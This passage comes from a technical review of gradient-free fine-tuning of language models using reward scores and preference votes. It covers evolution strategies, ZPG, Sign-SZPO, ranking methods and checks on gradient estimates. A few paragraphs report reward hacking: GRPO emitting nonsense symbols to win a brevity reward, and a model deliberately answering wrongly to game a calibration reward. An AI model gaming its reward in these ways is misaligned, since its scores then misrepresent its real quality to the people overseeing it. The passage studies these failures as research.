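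Like ZeNO's steps, the 32 rounds have to run in order, but processing several prompts together removes most of this disadvantage. When Kanai and colleagues grouped prompts of similar length and used 32 answers per prompt, AISP took 7.38 seconds per prompt and best-of-N took 6.83. Another weakness is that each mean is tied to a position in the answer, so if an early token changes, the later means apply to a different sentence from the one that produced them. This problem is limited early in the search, when the noise changed only about 10% of tokens.

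### Continuous prompts

The language model converts each token into a vector before processing it, so we can put any vectors we choose, even ones that match no token, in front of the user's question and perturb those. Twenty vectors of 4,096 numbers give 81,920 coordinates, far fewer than the model has weights, and the same vectors can be used for many questions.

*Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service* (Sun and colleagues, 2022) searches for such a prompt inside a random low-dimensional subspace. With a few labelled examples per task, it beat hand-written prompts and even prompt tuning with exact gradients. The objective was the loss on labelled classification examples, not a learned reward. Soft Reasoning, a method that Kanai and colleagues discuss, perturbs only the vector of the first generated token. It searches with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to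 the scores seen so far.

Preference training does not determine the reward's gradient with respect to the prompt. This does no harm here as long as every perturbed prompt is evaluated on the same questions, because the reward model receives only the user's question and the answer, not the tuned vectors.

A prompt of vectors requires a service that accepts vectors as input. If the language model accepts only text, best-of-N remains the basic option.

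### Evolution strategies with 30 directions

Evolution strategies (ES) perturb all of a model's weights. Earlier studies typically used 10,000 or more perturbed copies of a network per step, and their networks had at most a few million weights. Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies per step for language models with billions of weights.

```
Input: weights θ, reward R averaged over training prompts,
       radius μ = 0.001, learning rate η = 0.0005,
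       K = 30 directions, T = 500 steps

repeat T times:
    for k = 1 to K, in parallel:
        draw u_k from its own random seed, one normal number per weight
        a_k ← R(θ + μu_k), with greedy decoding
    m, s ← mean and standard deviation of the K scores
    θ ← θ + η · average of ((a_k − m)/s) u_k
return θ
```

Qiu and colleagues use the one-point estimator with the average score as its baseline, but they also divide by the spread of the scores, which removes information about the gradient's length. They deliberately left out antithetic pairs and other refinements. Their program stores only the random seeds and regenerates the noise layer by layer, so training takes little more memory than running the model.

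The main test was Countdown, in which the model writes an equation that combines a few given numbers to reach a target. A fixed rule checks the format and the answer. The table shows per cent accuracy from the 2026 version of the paper. PPO, GRPO and Dr.GRPO are policy-gradient methods.

| Model | Before training | PPO | Best GRPO | Dr.GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 27.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
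| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 57.0 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.9 | 13.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 50.2 | 61.2 |

ES used the same settings for every model, while each policy-gradient run had its own search for good settings. The baselines' accuracy still depended heavily on the implementation. For Qwen-2.5-7B, one implementation of GRPO reached at most 54.2% and another 57.0%. For the 1.5B model, switching implementations raised GRPO's accuracy from 14.8% to 27.8%.

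A replication by Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found the opposite. They compared Qiu and colleagues' ES code with a different implementation of GRPO on two small models and four tasks, and GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. On Countdown with Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GRPO reached 56.4% and ES 53.0%. Both figures are far above those in the table, perhaps partly because Abdi and colleagues report the best validation accuracy during a run. They describe ES as within three to four points of GRPO, but on Countdown with Llama-3.2-1B they report 15.2% for ES and 37.6% for GRPO. Differences between implementations are as large as those between methods, so the evidence supports ES as a workable alternative to policy gradients, but not as a better one.

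Qiu and colleagues found ES competitive with published policy-gradient models on harder mathematics. ES also raised accuracy from 2.5% to 69.5% on Sudoku and from 0.2% to 29.5% on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, but there was no policy-gradient run for comparison. According to the model card *Qwen2.5 Math 7B ES*, ES improves a model's first attempt while preserving the range of solutions it finds over many attempts, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best guess.

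### Does smoothing over weights prevent reward hacking?

Qiu and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-7B to give shorter answers, using a formula that rewards brevity. They trained on only two questions, one of them "3 + 5 =", and evaluated on eight. They used the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how far each model's answers had moved from the original model's.

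GRPO with little or no penalty on this divergence sometimes hacked the reward by producing a few nonsensical symbols. With a penalty large enough to prevent this, GRPO's best setting reached a reward of 0.911 and a divergence of 1.59. Without any penalty, ES reached a reward of 0.919 and a divergence of 0.81, and Qiu and colleagues saw no hacking. ES's results also varied much less than GRPO's across the four runs.

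They explain this by noting that ES optimises the average reward of a cloud of models with slightly different weights. A hack that works only for one exact setting of the weights raises this average very little. The argument is sound for such hacks, but a hack that works throughout the cloud raises the average just as well as a real improvement does. If the reward wrongly favours longer or more flattering answers, exploiting that error would probably work throughout the cloud.

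For example, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, used ES in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* to make a model's statements about whether it knows an answer match its accuracy. They warn that a model can hack a reward for the match alone by answering wrongly on purpose and always claiming ignorance. Their reward therefore gives one point for a correct answer and one for a matching statement, so the model gains nothing from deliberate mistakes.

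None of these ES experiments used a learned reward model. Countdown, mathematics, the puzzles, brevity and self-knowledge were all scored by fixed rules, as were Abdi and colleagues' tasks. The claim that ES is less prone to reward hacking so far rests mainly on one formula and eight test questions, and it remains untested with a reward model trained on human preferences.

### Why 30 directions can be enough

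The cosine of the angle between the true gradient and an estimate from K random directions in d dimensions is about √(K/d). With K = 30 and d = 7 billion, the cosine is about 0.00007 and the angle is about 89.996 degrees. Training works even though the estimate is almost perpendicular to the true gradient.

The usual explanation is the small effective dimension mentioned earlier. The idea goes back to the theory behind MeZO, which Malladi and colleagues introduced in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023). MeZO uses antithetic pairs and regenerates the noise from seeds, as ES does. To define the effective dimension, let h₁, h₂, … be the sizes of the reward's curvature along its principal directions, let L be the largest of them, and define

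D = (h₁ + h₂ + …)/L.

If every direction curves equally, D equals d. If 100 directions have curvature L and the rest are flat, D is 100.

A step along the estimate ĝ loses reward through curvature, and the loss is at most half the sum of hᵢ times the squared step in direction i. Errors in flat directions cost nothing. Repeating the earlier step-size calculation with this sum, a small radius and locally constant curvature gives a guaranteed average gain of

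‖g‖²K / (2L(K + D + 1)),

which is the earlier formula with D in place of d. For D = 100 and K = 30, the gain is 23% of what the exact gradient guarantees, however many weights the model has. If the gradient lies within the 100 curved directions, the cosine measured in those directions alone is about 0.48. The cosine of 0.00007 is so small because it also counts billions of errors that don't affect the reward.

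Qiu and colleagues' experience fits this account, since 30 directions worked for models from 0.5 to 8 billion weights with the same settings. If the number needed were proportional to d, it would have grown 16-fold. Cognizant AI Lab's *What Evolution Strategies for LLM Fine-Tuning Unlocked* (2026), a post by the ES paper's lead author, reports evidence of low-dimensional curvature from follow-up experiments on toy systems and large models. The post also explains that a small population would fail if only one rare direction improved the reward, because random search then becomes hopeless as d grows.

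The range of possible scores also limits the total curvature, h₁ + h₂ + …. On a hilltop where the reward is roughly quadratic, random perturbations lower the average score by μ²(h₁ + h₂ + …)/2. A Countdown score lies between 0 and 1.1, so at μ = 0.001 the total curvature can't exceed about 2.2 million, or an average of 0.0003 per weight for a model with 7 billion weights. The reward therefore can't curve strongly in every direction, but this doesn't show that D is small, because D also depends on L.

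Other evidence for a low dimension is weaker than it looks. Park, Meyerson and colleagues kept only the largest 10% of the weight changes from an ES run and retained about 75% of the improvement in self-knowledge. They suggest that a specialised subnetwork may be responsible. But ES changes are mostly Gaussian noise with a small signal added, so the largest 10% would keep 44% of the signal even if every weight mattered equally. The improvement retained may exceed 44% because the signal is somewhat concentrated in those weights, or only because the measure of self-knowledge levels off. The 10% they kept is also 150 million weights, which is not a low dimension.

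The theory also assumes a smooth reward, but greedy decoding makes the reward piecewise constant. Averaging over many prompts and over the cloud of perturbations smooths the steps, so the relevant curvature is that of the smoothed reward r_μ, which depends on the radius. Low effective dimension is the best available explanation, but nobody can yet use it to predict how large K must be for a new reward.

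### Forgetting

Changing a model's weights in directions that barely affect the training reward may still affect its other abilities. Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, a benchmark of common-sense sentence completion. With ES, Countdown accuracy came close to its best value after about 200 steps. Further training brought almost no gain, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10% below its best value, whereas it stayed stable with GRPO.

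After 500 steps, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO. About 95% of GRPO's weight changes were smaller than 0.000001, while ES had changed nearly every weight by more than that. Abdi and colleagues argue that these large, dense changes cause the forgetting. Some of GRPO's sparsity may come from rounding, since a weight near 0.02 stored in bfloat16 can change only in steps of about 0.0001.

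The large movement follows from the ES algorithm itself, which rescales the scores to a standard deviation of 1. Each step therefore changes a typical weight by η/√K, or 0.00009, even if the scores are pure noise. These changes point in nearly unrelated directions from step to step, so after 500 steps a typical weight has moved by 0.002. Across 1.5 billion weights, the total distance is about 79. The useful part, along the gradient, would be only 0.25 if the gradient pointed the same way throughout and the reward were linear. GRPO's total movement, about a thousandth of 79 or 0.08, is of the same order as this useful part, and almost all the rest of the ES movement is noise.

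This calculation suggests some remedies. Stopping at 200 steps would have avoided much of the damage. Using four times as many directions halves the noise. Halving the learning rate does too, but it also slows learning. Pulling the weights towards their original values would limit the drift. With ES, the reward can also include a test of old abilities, even if that test isn't differentiable. Abdi and colleagues tested forgetting with one model, one new task and one old one, so they haven't established how severe the problem is in general. Their result is consistent with the low KL divergence in the brevity experiment, which involved a different task and measured the divergence on a handful of simple questions.

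### Cheaper perturbations of the weights

Generating a random number for every weight takes time, and each perturbed model needs its own large matrix multiplications. EGGROLL, the method in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), reduces both kinds of work by perturbing each weight matrix with a product of thin random matrices. In the simplest case, the noise for an m × n matrix W is abᵀ, where a and b are Gaussian vectors of lengths m and n. A matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights then needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. Multiplying an input by the perturbed matrix gives the usual product with W plus a multiple of a, so many perturbed models can share the large multiplication by W.

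The entries of abᵀ are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so the estimate still averages to the gradient when the radius is small. For a single matrix, the estimate's average squared length is (m + 2)(n + 2)‖g‖², which at this size is 0.1% more than the (mn + 2)‖g‖² for full Gaussian noise. The update isn't confined to a small subspace, because each direction uses new vectors and the average of 30 such products generally has rank 30.

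LoRA, a common way to save memory, does confine the search, because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to them. Ouyang and colleagues argue that this lowers the variance but discards information about curvature in the full space. Their method, ENGINE, trains mostly in the LoRA coordinates but periodically perturbs the full weights to measure curvature, which it uses to correct the LoRA updates. It needed up to 2.61 times fewer forward passes than LOREN, an earlier curvature-based method, to reach LOREN's best accuracy. This suggests that even if few directions matter, a fixed low-rank subspace may miss some of them. The tests minimised losses on labelled benchmarks, so they don't show how ENGINE would behave with a reward model.

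Small updates can also vanish when the weights are coarsely rounded. The Cognizant post describes Quantized Evolution Strategies, which accumulate the part of each update lost to rounding until the total is large enough to change a stored weight.

### Training on a learned reward model

Weight perturbation has rarely been tested with a learned reward. *Visualising Policy-Reward Interplay to Inform Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation of Large Language Models* (Galatolo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tests it on Llama-3.2-1B using a method called ZOPrO, which alternates between training the language model and updating the reward model on the language model's new answers. ZOPrO uses antithetic pairs, but its directions start each round along the language model's previous overall update and gradually become random. Early in each round, it therefore mostly measures whether continuing in the same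 direction still helps.

It also removes from the random part any component along the reward model's latest update. Galatolo and colleagues chose this because they had found that the two models' updates were consistently at right angles. But two unrelated vectors in a billion dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.00003, so chance alone would produce nearly right angles. Removing one direction out of a billion also leaves the noise practically unchanged. Any benefit probably comes from reusing the previous update.

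The table shows how much the average reward changed over one round and how long the round took. RLOO is a policy-gradient method that uses the other answers' scores as its baseline.

| Task | PPO | RLOO | ZOPrO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | −0.4 in 5 h 30 min | +0.5 in 5 h | +0.25 in 1 h 20 min |
| Summarisation | +0.7 in 49 min | +0.15 in 42 min | +0.17 in 14 min |
| Translation | +0.11 in 75 min | +0.20 in 36 min | +0.15 in 6 min |

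ZOPrO's peak memory was 12 GB, compared with 18 GB or more for the other methods. It gained more reward per minute than RLOO on all three tasks, but slightly less than PPO on summarisation. Reward per minute favours short runs, because improvement usually slows as training continues. Galatolo and colleagues also found the method very sensitive to its radius and learning rate, and poor choices made the model incoherent.

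The paper judged progress mainly by the learned reward and did not compare the methods' outputs using human ratings or an independent judge. The sample outputs show the risk of relying on the learned reward. In one German translation, "testifying" became "testete" ("tested"), so the sentence no longer made sense, yet the reward model gave it 2.67, the higher score of the two translations in the paper.

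## Working from preferences when no score is returned

A preference oracle indicates only which of two outputs is better. The estimators described so far subtract one score from another, so with a preference oracle they need a substitute for that difference.

The right substitute for a score depends on whether the judge always gives the same answer to the same comparison. If a service scores two outputs with a fixed reward model and reports only which score is higher, its answer is exact however close the scores are, so the radius μ can be tiny and repeating a query adds nothing. People, and language-model judges that sample their verdicts, may answer differently when asked again. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the better output's share of the votes rises with the difference in reward, so repeated votes indicate the size of the difference as well as which output is better, but they provide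 very little information when the two outputs are nearly equal in reward.

### Ten thousand votes for a difference of 0.02

For a small reward difference Δ, the better output wins a vote with probability close to 1/2 + Δ/4. The share of M independent votes has a standard error of about 1/(2√M). The signal equals one standard error when

M = 4/Δ².

When two outputs differ in reward by 0.02, the better one is preferred 50.5% of the time. Identifying it takes 10,000 votes, and even then the majority picks the worse output about 16% of the time. When the rewards differ by 1, the better output is preferred 73% of the time, and only four votes are needed.

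For a linear reward with gradient g, the two outputs of an antithetic pair differ by about 2μ‖g‖, where μ is the smoothing radius. With M votes per pair, the smallest useful radius is therefore about 1/(√M‖g‖), so halving the radius requires four times as many votes. The outputs should typically differ by two points of reward with one vote per pair, but a difference of 0.2 is enough with 100 votes.

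The votes can be spread over different pairs. Each vote counts as +1 if x + μu wins and −1 if it loses. For small differences the vote averages Δ/2, so the vote times u/μ has the same mean as the antithetic estimate. The table shows how many pairs, with one vote each, bring the estimate to within about 45 degrees of the gradient, assuming a linear reward with d = 100 and a gradient of length 1.

| Radius μ | Typical difference in reward | Pairs needed |
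|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 10,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1,300 |
| 1 | 2 | 270 |
| Any, with exact comparisons | – | 160 |

With exact scores, about 100 pairs would be enough. At μ = 0.01, collecting 10,000 votes on each pair would reduce the number of pairs needed to 200 but require two million votes in total, so using new pairs is again better than collecting more votes on each pair if generating outputs takes little compute.

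A large radius μ increases the smoothing bias. With K pairs and one vote per pair, the noise error is about d/(Kμ²), and the squared bias is at most μ²L²d. Setting both to ε² gives K = d²L²/ε⁴, or 160,000 votes for d = 100, L = 1 and ε = 0.5. Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles*, prove that no method can improve on the order d²/ε⁴ in the worst case. If the second derivatives also change at a bounded rate, the order falls to d²/ε³.

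With noisy votes, μ should therefore be close to the largest value that curvature allows. As with written scores, using the judge's probabilities can avoid this noise if the service reveals them. If the judge writes no critique first, one call then replaces thousands of votes. Averaging over both orders of the answers also reduces any bias towards the one shown first.

### Inverting the preference curve

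Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, convert votes back into reward differences. Their method, ZPG, trains a policy without a learned reward model. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw a direction v of length 1 at random and make a copy of the policy with weights θ + μv.
2. Run the original and the copy N times each, which gives N pairs of results.
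3. Collect M votes on each pair and compute the share p that prefers the copy's result. Keep p slightly away from 0 and 1.
4. Convert each share into a reward difference, ln(p/(1 − p)), and average over the N pairs.
5. Multiply the average by dv/μ and move the weights along the resulting vector.

Other preference curves need a different formula in step 4.

Comparing θ + μv with θ gives a forward-difference estimator, but without the usual saving in queries, because each vote applies to only one pair. Comparing θ + μv with θ − μv instead would double the typical difference and cut the votes needed per pair to about a quarter.

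The guarantee assumes that the preference curve is known, that its inverse is not too steep, and that the average reward is a smooth function of the weights. If rewards lie between 0 and H, the average squared gradient after T steps is of order

Hd/T + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd^1.5/√N.

The second term arises because the logarithm in step 4 is curved, so errors in p don't cancel exactly. The estimator multiplies the resulting bias by d/μ, so Zhang and Ying keep μ moderate instead of shrinking it as the run gets longer. Under their bound, bringing the squared gradient down to ε takes on the order of d⁸/ε⁵ votes, so doubling d multiplies the number of votes by 256. The bound is pessimistic for the Bradley–Terry curve. It is based on a bias of order 1/√M, or 0.1 for 100 votes, but the actual bias at a true difference of 1 is about 0.012.

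The experiment used a grid of 25 squares, some with rewards or penalties, on which an agent made 20 moves. Each move went the wrong way with probability 0.4. The policy had only 100 parameters, and every update used 1,000 pairs with 1,000 simulated votes each, for a total of a million votes. The final policy earned 1.94 on average. Training a reward model and then optimising a policy against it with PPO gave 1.80. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on labelled pairs without a separate reward model, gave −4.13, and a version of DPO that collects new pairs during training gave 1.71.

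The lead over PPO is small, and the reported margins of ±0.09 come from repeated evaluations of a policy, not from repeated training runs. The simulated judges also followed the same curve that the algorithm inverted, so this test gives little evidence of how the algorithm would perform with voters whose curve is unknown.

### Keeping only the sign

Zhang and Ying, in *Sign-SZPO* (2026), no longer assume a known curve. Their algorithm draws a Gaussian direction u and asks N times whether a batch of D results from the perturbed policy is better than a batch from the current one. It moves the weights along u if most answers favour the perturbed policy, and along −u otherwise. Because the algorithm uses only the majority answer, it works with any curve that is smooth, symmetrical and increasing.

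For a linear reward and correct majorities, the expected value of ±u points exactly along the gradient, even though the size of the difference is discarded. Reaching a given angle to the gradient takes only π/2 times as many directions as with exact scores, which is why the last row of the earlier table has 160 instead of 100. However, the expected value has a length of 0.80 no matter how steep the reward is, so the steps don't shrink near a peak and the algorithm has to reduce its step size over time.

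The guaranteed gradient length, up to logarithms and constants, is

√d (√(H/T) + 1/N^(1/4) + √ε_D),

where ε_D is the difference in average reward above which votes reliably favour the better policy. It is at most of order H/√D, and more steps don't reduce it. *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons* (2025) studies a related case, in which the judge compares two noisy hidden scores. According to a table in a later paper by El Bakkali and colleagues, it needs on the order of d/ε² comparisons if that noise is no larger than about ε.

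Zhang and Ying give an example in which the votes favour the worse policy. Policy A always earns 1. Policy B takes a safe 2 with probability q, and otherwise takes a gamble that pays 5 one time in five and nothing the rest of the time. B earns 1 + q on average, so it is better for every positive q. If judges always choose the larger reward, B wins a share 0.2 + 0.8q of comparisons with A, which is less than half when q is below 0.375. With Bradley–Terry votes, the threshold is 0.277.

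The same thing can happen when a language model answers many prompts, because a change that makes most answers slightly worse and a few much better may lose the vote. Larger batches help, but each judge then has to weigh many results at once. Inverting the curve separately for each pair would recover the average difference, provided the curve is right and each pair has enough votes.

The main experiment trained two simulated robots, starting from policies that imitated an expert. Each update used one pair of runs and 101 simulated judges. The judges' preferences followed either the Bradley–Terry (logistic) curve or a straight line, while ZPG and the reward model always assumed the logistic curve. The table gives the average final reward over 50 random seeds.

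| Robot and true curve | ZPG | Sign-SZPO | Reward model and PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, logistic | 1,734 | 1,589 | 9 |
| HalfCheetah, linear | 1,346 | 1,542 | −37 |
| Hopper, logistic | 3,079 | 3,055 | 195 |
| Hopper, linear | 2,831 | 3,006 | 195 |

When the curve changed, ZPG lost 388 and 248 points on the two robots, while Sign-SZPO lost fewer than 50 on each. The wrong curve may not explain all of ZPG's loss, because the linear judges were also less decisive about near-ties. ZPG still did far better than the reward model, since inverting an incorrect curve distorts the length of a step but usually not its sign. The reward model is a weak baseline here, because it learned only from runs of the initial policy and did not improve during training.

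### Ranking a batch

A judge who sees several outputs at once can put them in order. The ZO-RankSGD algorithm, which Tang, Rybin and Chang (2024) introduced in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback*, uses this to get more from each output. It generates m outputs at x + μu₁, …, x + μu_m and asks for the best k in order. The ranking implies

km − k(k + 1)/2

pairwise comparisons, and the estimate is the average of u_winner − u_loser over all of them. With a full ranking of five outputs there are ten comparisons, and the directions get weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0, −0.2 and −0.4 from best to worst.

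Ranking a few outputs fully is better than picking the best of many. Picking the best of 100 implies 99 comparisons and ranking ten implies only 45, but all 99 comparisons involve the same winner, so their errors don't average out. For a linear reward, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the gradient is typically as follows.

| Feedback | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Exact scores of 10 outputs | 2.9/√d |
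| Full ranking of 10 outputs | 2.8/√d |
| Best of 100 outputs | 2.5/√d |
| Winners of 5 antithetic pairs | 1.8/√d |

The paper's experiments show the same pattern. On two test functions with 100 variables, a full ranking of ten outputs worked better than picking the best of 100, and about as well as using the actual values. On three simulated robots, rankings of five runs again did about as well as numerical rewards.

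Tang, Rybin and Chang assume a smooth objective and error-free rankings. They prove that the smallest gradient found in T steps has an expected length of order √(d/T). The algorithm also worked in their tests with ranking errors, but the theory doesn't cover such errors. They advise making the radius as small as possible while people can still tell the outputs apart.

*Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback* also uses its authors' own rankings of Stable Diffusion images to adjust the latent noise, with no independent raters. In the examples shown, hands and eyes became more accurate and a missing glass of orange juice appeared. The paper reports that images optimised for CLIP's score of how well they matched the prompt were sometimes worse than the originals.

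A few rankings also give little information about the gradient in 16,384 dimensions, where ranking ten images gives an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.02. Some of the improvement may come from the line search. After each estimate, the algorithm can show the user the current image and several steps of different lengths, then keep the favourite. This is a form of best-of-N and doesn't need an accurate gradient.

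Curvature can undo the advantage of ranking, because an output may rank highly due to curvature rather than slope. *When Do Rankings Beat Signs?* (Pan, Xia and Chan, 2026) shows how to cancel part of this effect. Suppose x + μa ranks above x + μb, while x − μa ranks below x − μb. For a quadratic reward, curvature adds the same amount at x + μa as at x − μa, so it cannot produce both rankings, and the slope along a must be greater than the slope along b.

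If curvature varies little with direction, one round of rankings is enough to estimate the gradient's direction to within an angle ε, using about d + √(d/ε) outputs, up to logarithmic factors. Using only the winners of antithetic pairs takes on the order of d/ε outputs. If curvature can be arbitrarily large relative to the gradient, full rankings have no such advantage in the worst case. In tests on two regression problems, the reversed comparisons brought the optimiser closer to the optimum than pair winners or ZO-RankSGD did. These results assume exact rankings, which people can't provide when outputs are nearly equal.

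### When only a few directions matter

The factor of d² in the number of votes would rule out training a large model. *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (El Bakkali, Bouftini and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with k², where k is the intrinsic dimension, meaning that the reward depends on only k fixed combinations of the d coordinates. This assumption is related to low effective dimension but stricter. The algorithm tries a random Gaussian step and keeps it only if the judge prefers the result.

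The number of votes needed depends heavily on how reliable votes are when two outputs are nearly tied. If every vote is right with probability at least 1/2 + p, even on near-ties, reaching a gradient of length ε takes on the order of k/(p²ε²) votes. If votes become less reliable as the difference shrinks, as in the Bradley–Terry model, each step needs a majority of many votes, and the total rises to the order of k²/ε⁴. With k = 207, ε = 0.1, p = 0.2 and all constants set to one, that is about 500,000 votes in the first case and 430 million in the second.

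The value of 207 is the intrinsic dimension measured for RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million weights, on one fine-tuning task. For the smaller BERT-Base it was 1,608. The random search matched ordinary training in fewer steps when k was lower, even when the model was larger. But this experiment compared computed losses on the same batch instead of asking a judge, so it supports the role of k but not the vote counts. With simulated votes on six control tasks, the method was competitive with PPO on a reward model, DPO and ZPG.

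Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ComPO*, also use comparisons to train language models, but they use pairs of answers that people have already labelled instead of collecting new votes. A random change to the weights counts as an improvement if it makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. ComPO tries 1,600 to 1,800 changes to the model's output layer, adds up the directions with the appropriate signs, and keeps only the largest entries of the sum, about 1% of them in two of the models.

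The guarantee barely depends on d, because it assumes that the gradient is close to sparse. It also assumes that there is a smooth function f that is lower for one model than another exactly when the first improves on the second. In general no such function exists. An example with three models and their probabilities for the two answers can show this.

| Model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
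|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Neither A nor B improves on the other, so f(A) = f(B). The same holds for B and C, so f(B) = f(C). But C improves on A, which requires f(C) < f(A).

In the experiments, each model was trained with DPO on the clearer pairs, then with ComPO on 100 pairs whose two answers were about equally likely. Llama-3-Instruct-8B trained this way had a length-adjusted win rate of 35.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 32.6% after DPO on all pairs. Mistral-Instruct-7B's win rate was 26.2% with ComPO and 24.1% with DPO alone, but on Arena-Hard, another benchmark, it scored 10.5% with ComPO and 14.4% with DPO alone. The ComPO figures are the best of five trials, which exaggerates its advantage. Running ComPO requires the model's weights, and anyone who has them could compute the exact gradients of both answers' probabilities by backpropagation.

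### Magnitude, disagreement and cycles

If all rewards double and the preference curve becomes half as steep, every vote keeps the same probability. Unless the curve is known, votes therefore determine the gradient only up to a positive factor. Tuning the step size compensates for this factor if the factor is the same for every voter.

When raters disagree, their votes may not reveal even the sign of the average reward's gradient. Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong describe a case with two raters and a single coordinate z. In one population the raters' rewards are 3z and −z, which average to z. In the other they are z and −3z, which average to −z. If both raters always vote for the output they prefer, the two populations produce identical votes, so no number of comparisons can determine which sign the average gradient has.

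Bradley–Terry votes can reflect how strongly a rater prefers one output to another, because a rater with a stronger preference votes more consistently. The table shows the average share of votes for an output at z over one at 0.

| z | Rewards 3z and −z | Rewards z and −3z |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 61.1% | 38.9% |
| 5 | 50.3% | 49.7% |

At z = 5 both raters are almost certain of their choice, so their votes no longer show which rater has the stronger preference. The radius therefore has an upper limit even when the reward is linear. Keeping each rater's votes separate and inverting the curve for each rater also helps, as long as no rater's votes are unanimous.

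Sometimes no reward function fits the votes. Suppose three raters rank the same outputs A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Each rater is consistent, but two-thirds of them prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The estimators still return a direction in such cases, but it need not be the gradient of anything. For example, let y win against x with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(x₁y₂ − x₂y₁))).

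The estimated direction at x is then proportional to (−x₂, x₁), which is perpendicular to x. An optimiser following this direction circles the origin, and a majority prefers each new point to the one before.

Nash learning does not assume a reward and looks for a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons. Zhang and Ying object that when a true reward exists, the most preferred policy may not have the highest reward.

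Votes on triples of outputs can reveal cycles before optimisation starts. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the values of ln(p/(1 − p)) for A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. In the three-rater example they add up to 2.1. With 400 votes on each pair, the standard error of the sum is about 0.2, so a cycle that strong would be easy to detect.

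## Testing the estimate and detecting reward over-optimisation

A reward model that we can only query provides no gradient to check an estimate against, so the first test uses a different model whose gradient we can compute. The next tests use the queried model itself. These tests can show that an estimate is sound, but we need outside judges to determine whether following it improves the output.

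### Rehearsing on an open reward model

The estimator can be tested before it is used on the closed service by running it on an open reward model that takes the same kind of input, with the service's rounding and noise added to the scores. Backpropagation through the open model gives the exact gradient, which can be compared with the estimate using cosine similarity.

Even a correct program usually produces an estimate with a small cosine similarity to the true gradient. For a linear reward and exact scores, the cosine should be about √(K/(K + d + 1)), where K is the number of random directions and d is the number of coordinates perturbed. This is 0.30 for d = 1000 and K = 100. Perturbing only 50 coordinates with 1,000 directions raises it to 0.98, which makes programming errors such as a reversed sign or a mismatched random seed obvious.

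If the cosine is lower than expected, comparing the estimate with the average of the exact gradients at many points in the cloud helps identify the cause. Unless the reward has jumps, this average approaches the gradient of the smoothed reward r_μ. The cause is smoothing bias if the estimate matches the average but not the gradient at x, and noise or a programming error if it matches neither.

*GRZO* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning language models without backpropagation, reports such a rehearsal on one block of Llama3-8B with 218 million weights, using a training loss rather than a reward. Over 3,000 trials, the average cosine for one random direction was about 0.000053, close to the 0.000054 given by the formula √(2/(πd)) in *AGZO* (2026). With 32 directions the cosine rose to 0.00035, slightly less than the 0.00038 expected if the same function were used for every direction. Each direction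 used a different training example, and the gradients for two examples had an average cosine of only 0.83.

The rehearsal should cover several points along a run, because the gradient and curvature change. *AGZO* restricts its perturbations to a subspace derived from the network's activations. It compares its estimates with exact gradients throughout fine-tuning and finds that its perturbations stay better aligned with those gradients than MeZO's.

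### Splitting the directions in half

The closed model may be rougher or noisier than the rehearsal model. One can test an estimate on the closed model by drawing 2K directions, computing one estimate from each half, and measuring the cosine between the two estimates.

For a linear reward with gradient g, each half gives g plus an error that averages to zero. The two errors are independent, so the inner product of the estimates averages ‖g‖². The squared length of each estimate averages ‖g‖² + (d + 1)‖g‖²/K. In high dimensions the cosine is close to the ratio of these averages,

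expected agreement = K/(K + d + 1).

At d = 1000 and K = 100, the agreement is 0.09. The inner product of one estimate with g itself also averages ‖g‖², but only the estimate has an inflated length. Its cosine with the true gradient is therefore the square root of the agreement, or 0.30. Averaging the two halves raises the expected cosine to 0.41.

Noise in the scores lowers the expected agreement to K/(K + 1 + d(1 + ν)), where ν is the relative noise variance from the pilot run. For ν = 0.5, the expected agreement is 0.06. Agreement well below the expected value suggests curvature or more noise than in the pilot run.

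Two unrelated vectors in d dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√d, which is 0.03 for d = 1000, so an agreement of 0.09 is nearly three standard deviations above chance. For latent noise with 16,384 coordinates, the test needs about 400 directions in each half to reach the same significance. With 30 directions and billions of weights, the test can't detect anything.

Even perfect agreement between the halves doesn't rule out bias, because both share it. In the earlier ripple example, both would give a slope of +1 where the true slope is −4. Two image-difference estimates would also agree on a direction that the generator has reshaped. If all the perturbations lie in one subspace, the halves can agree closely and still miss most of the gradient.

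### Predicting fresh scores

A gradient estimate ĝ predicts that the two scores along a new direction v will differ by

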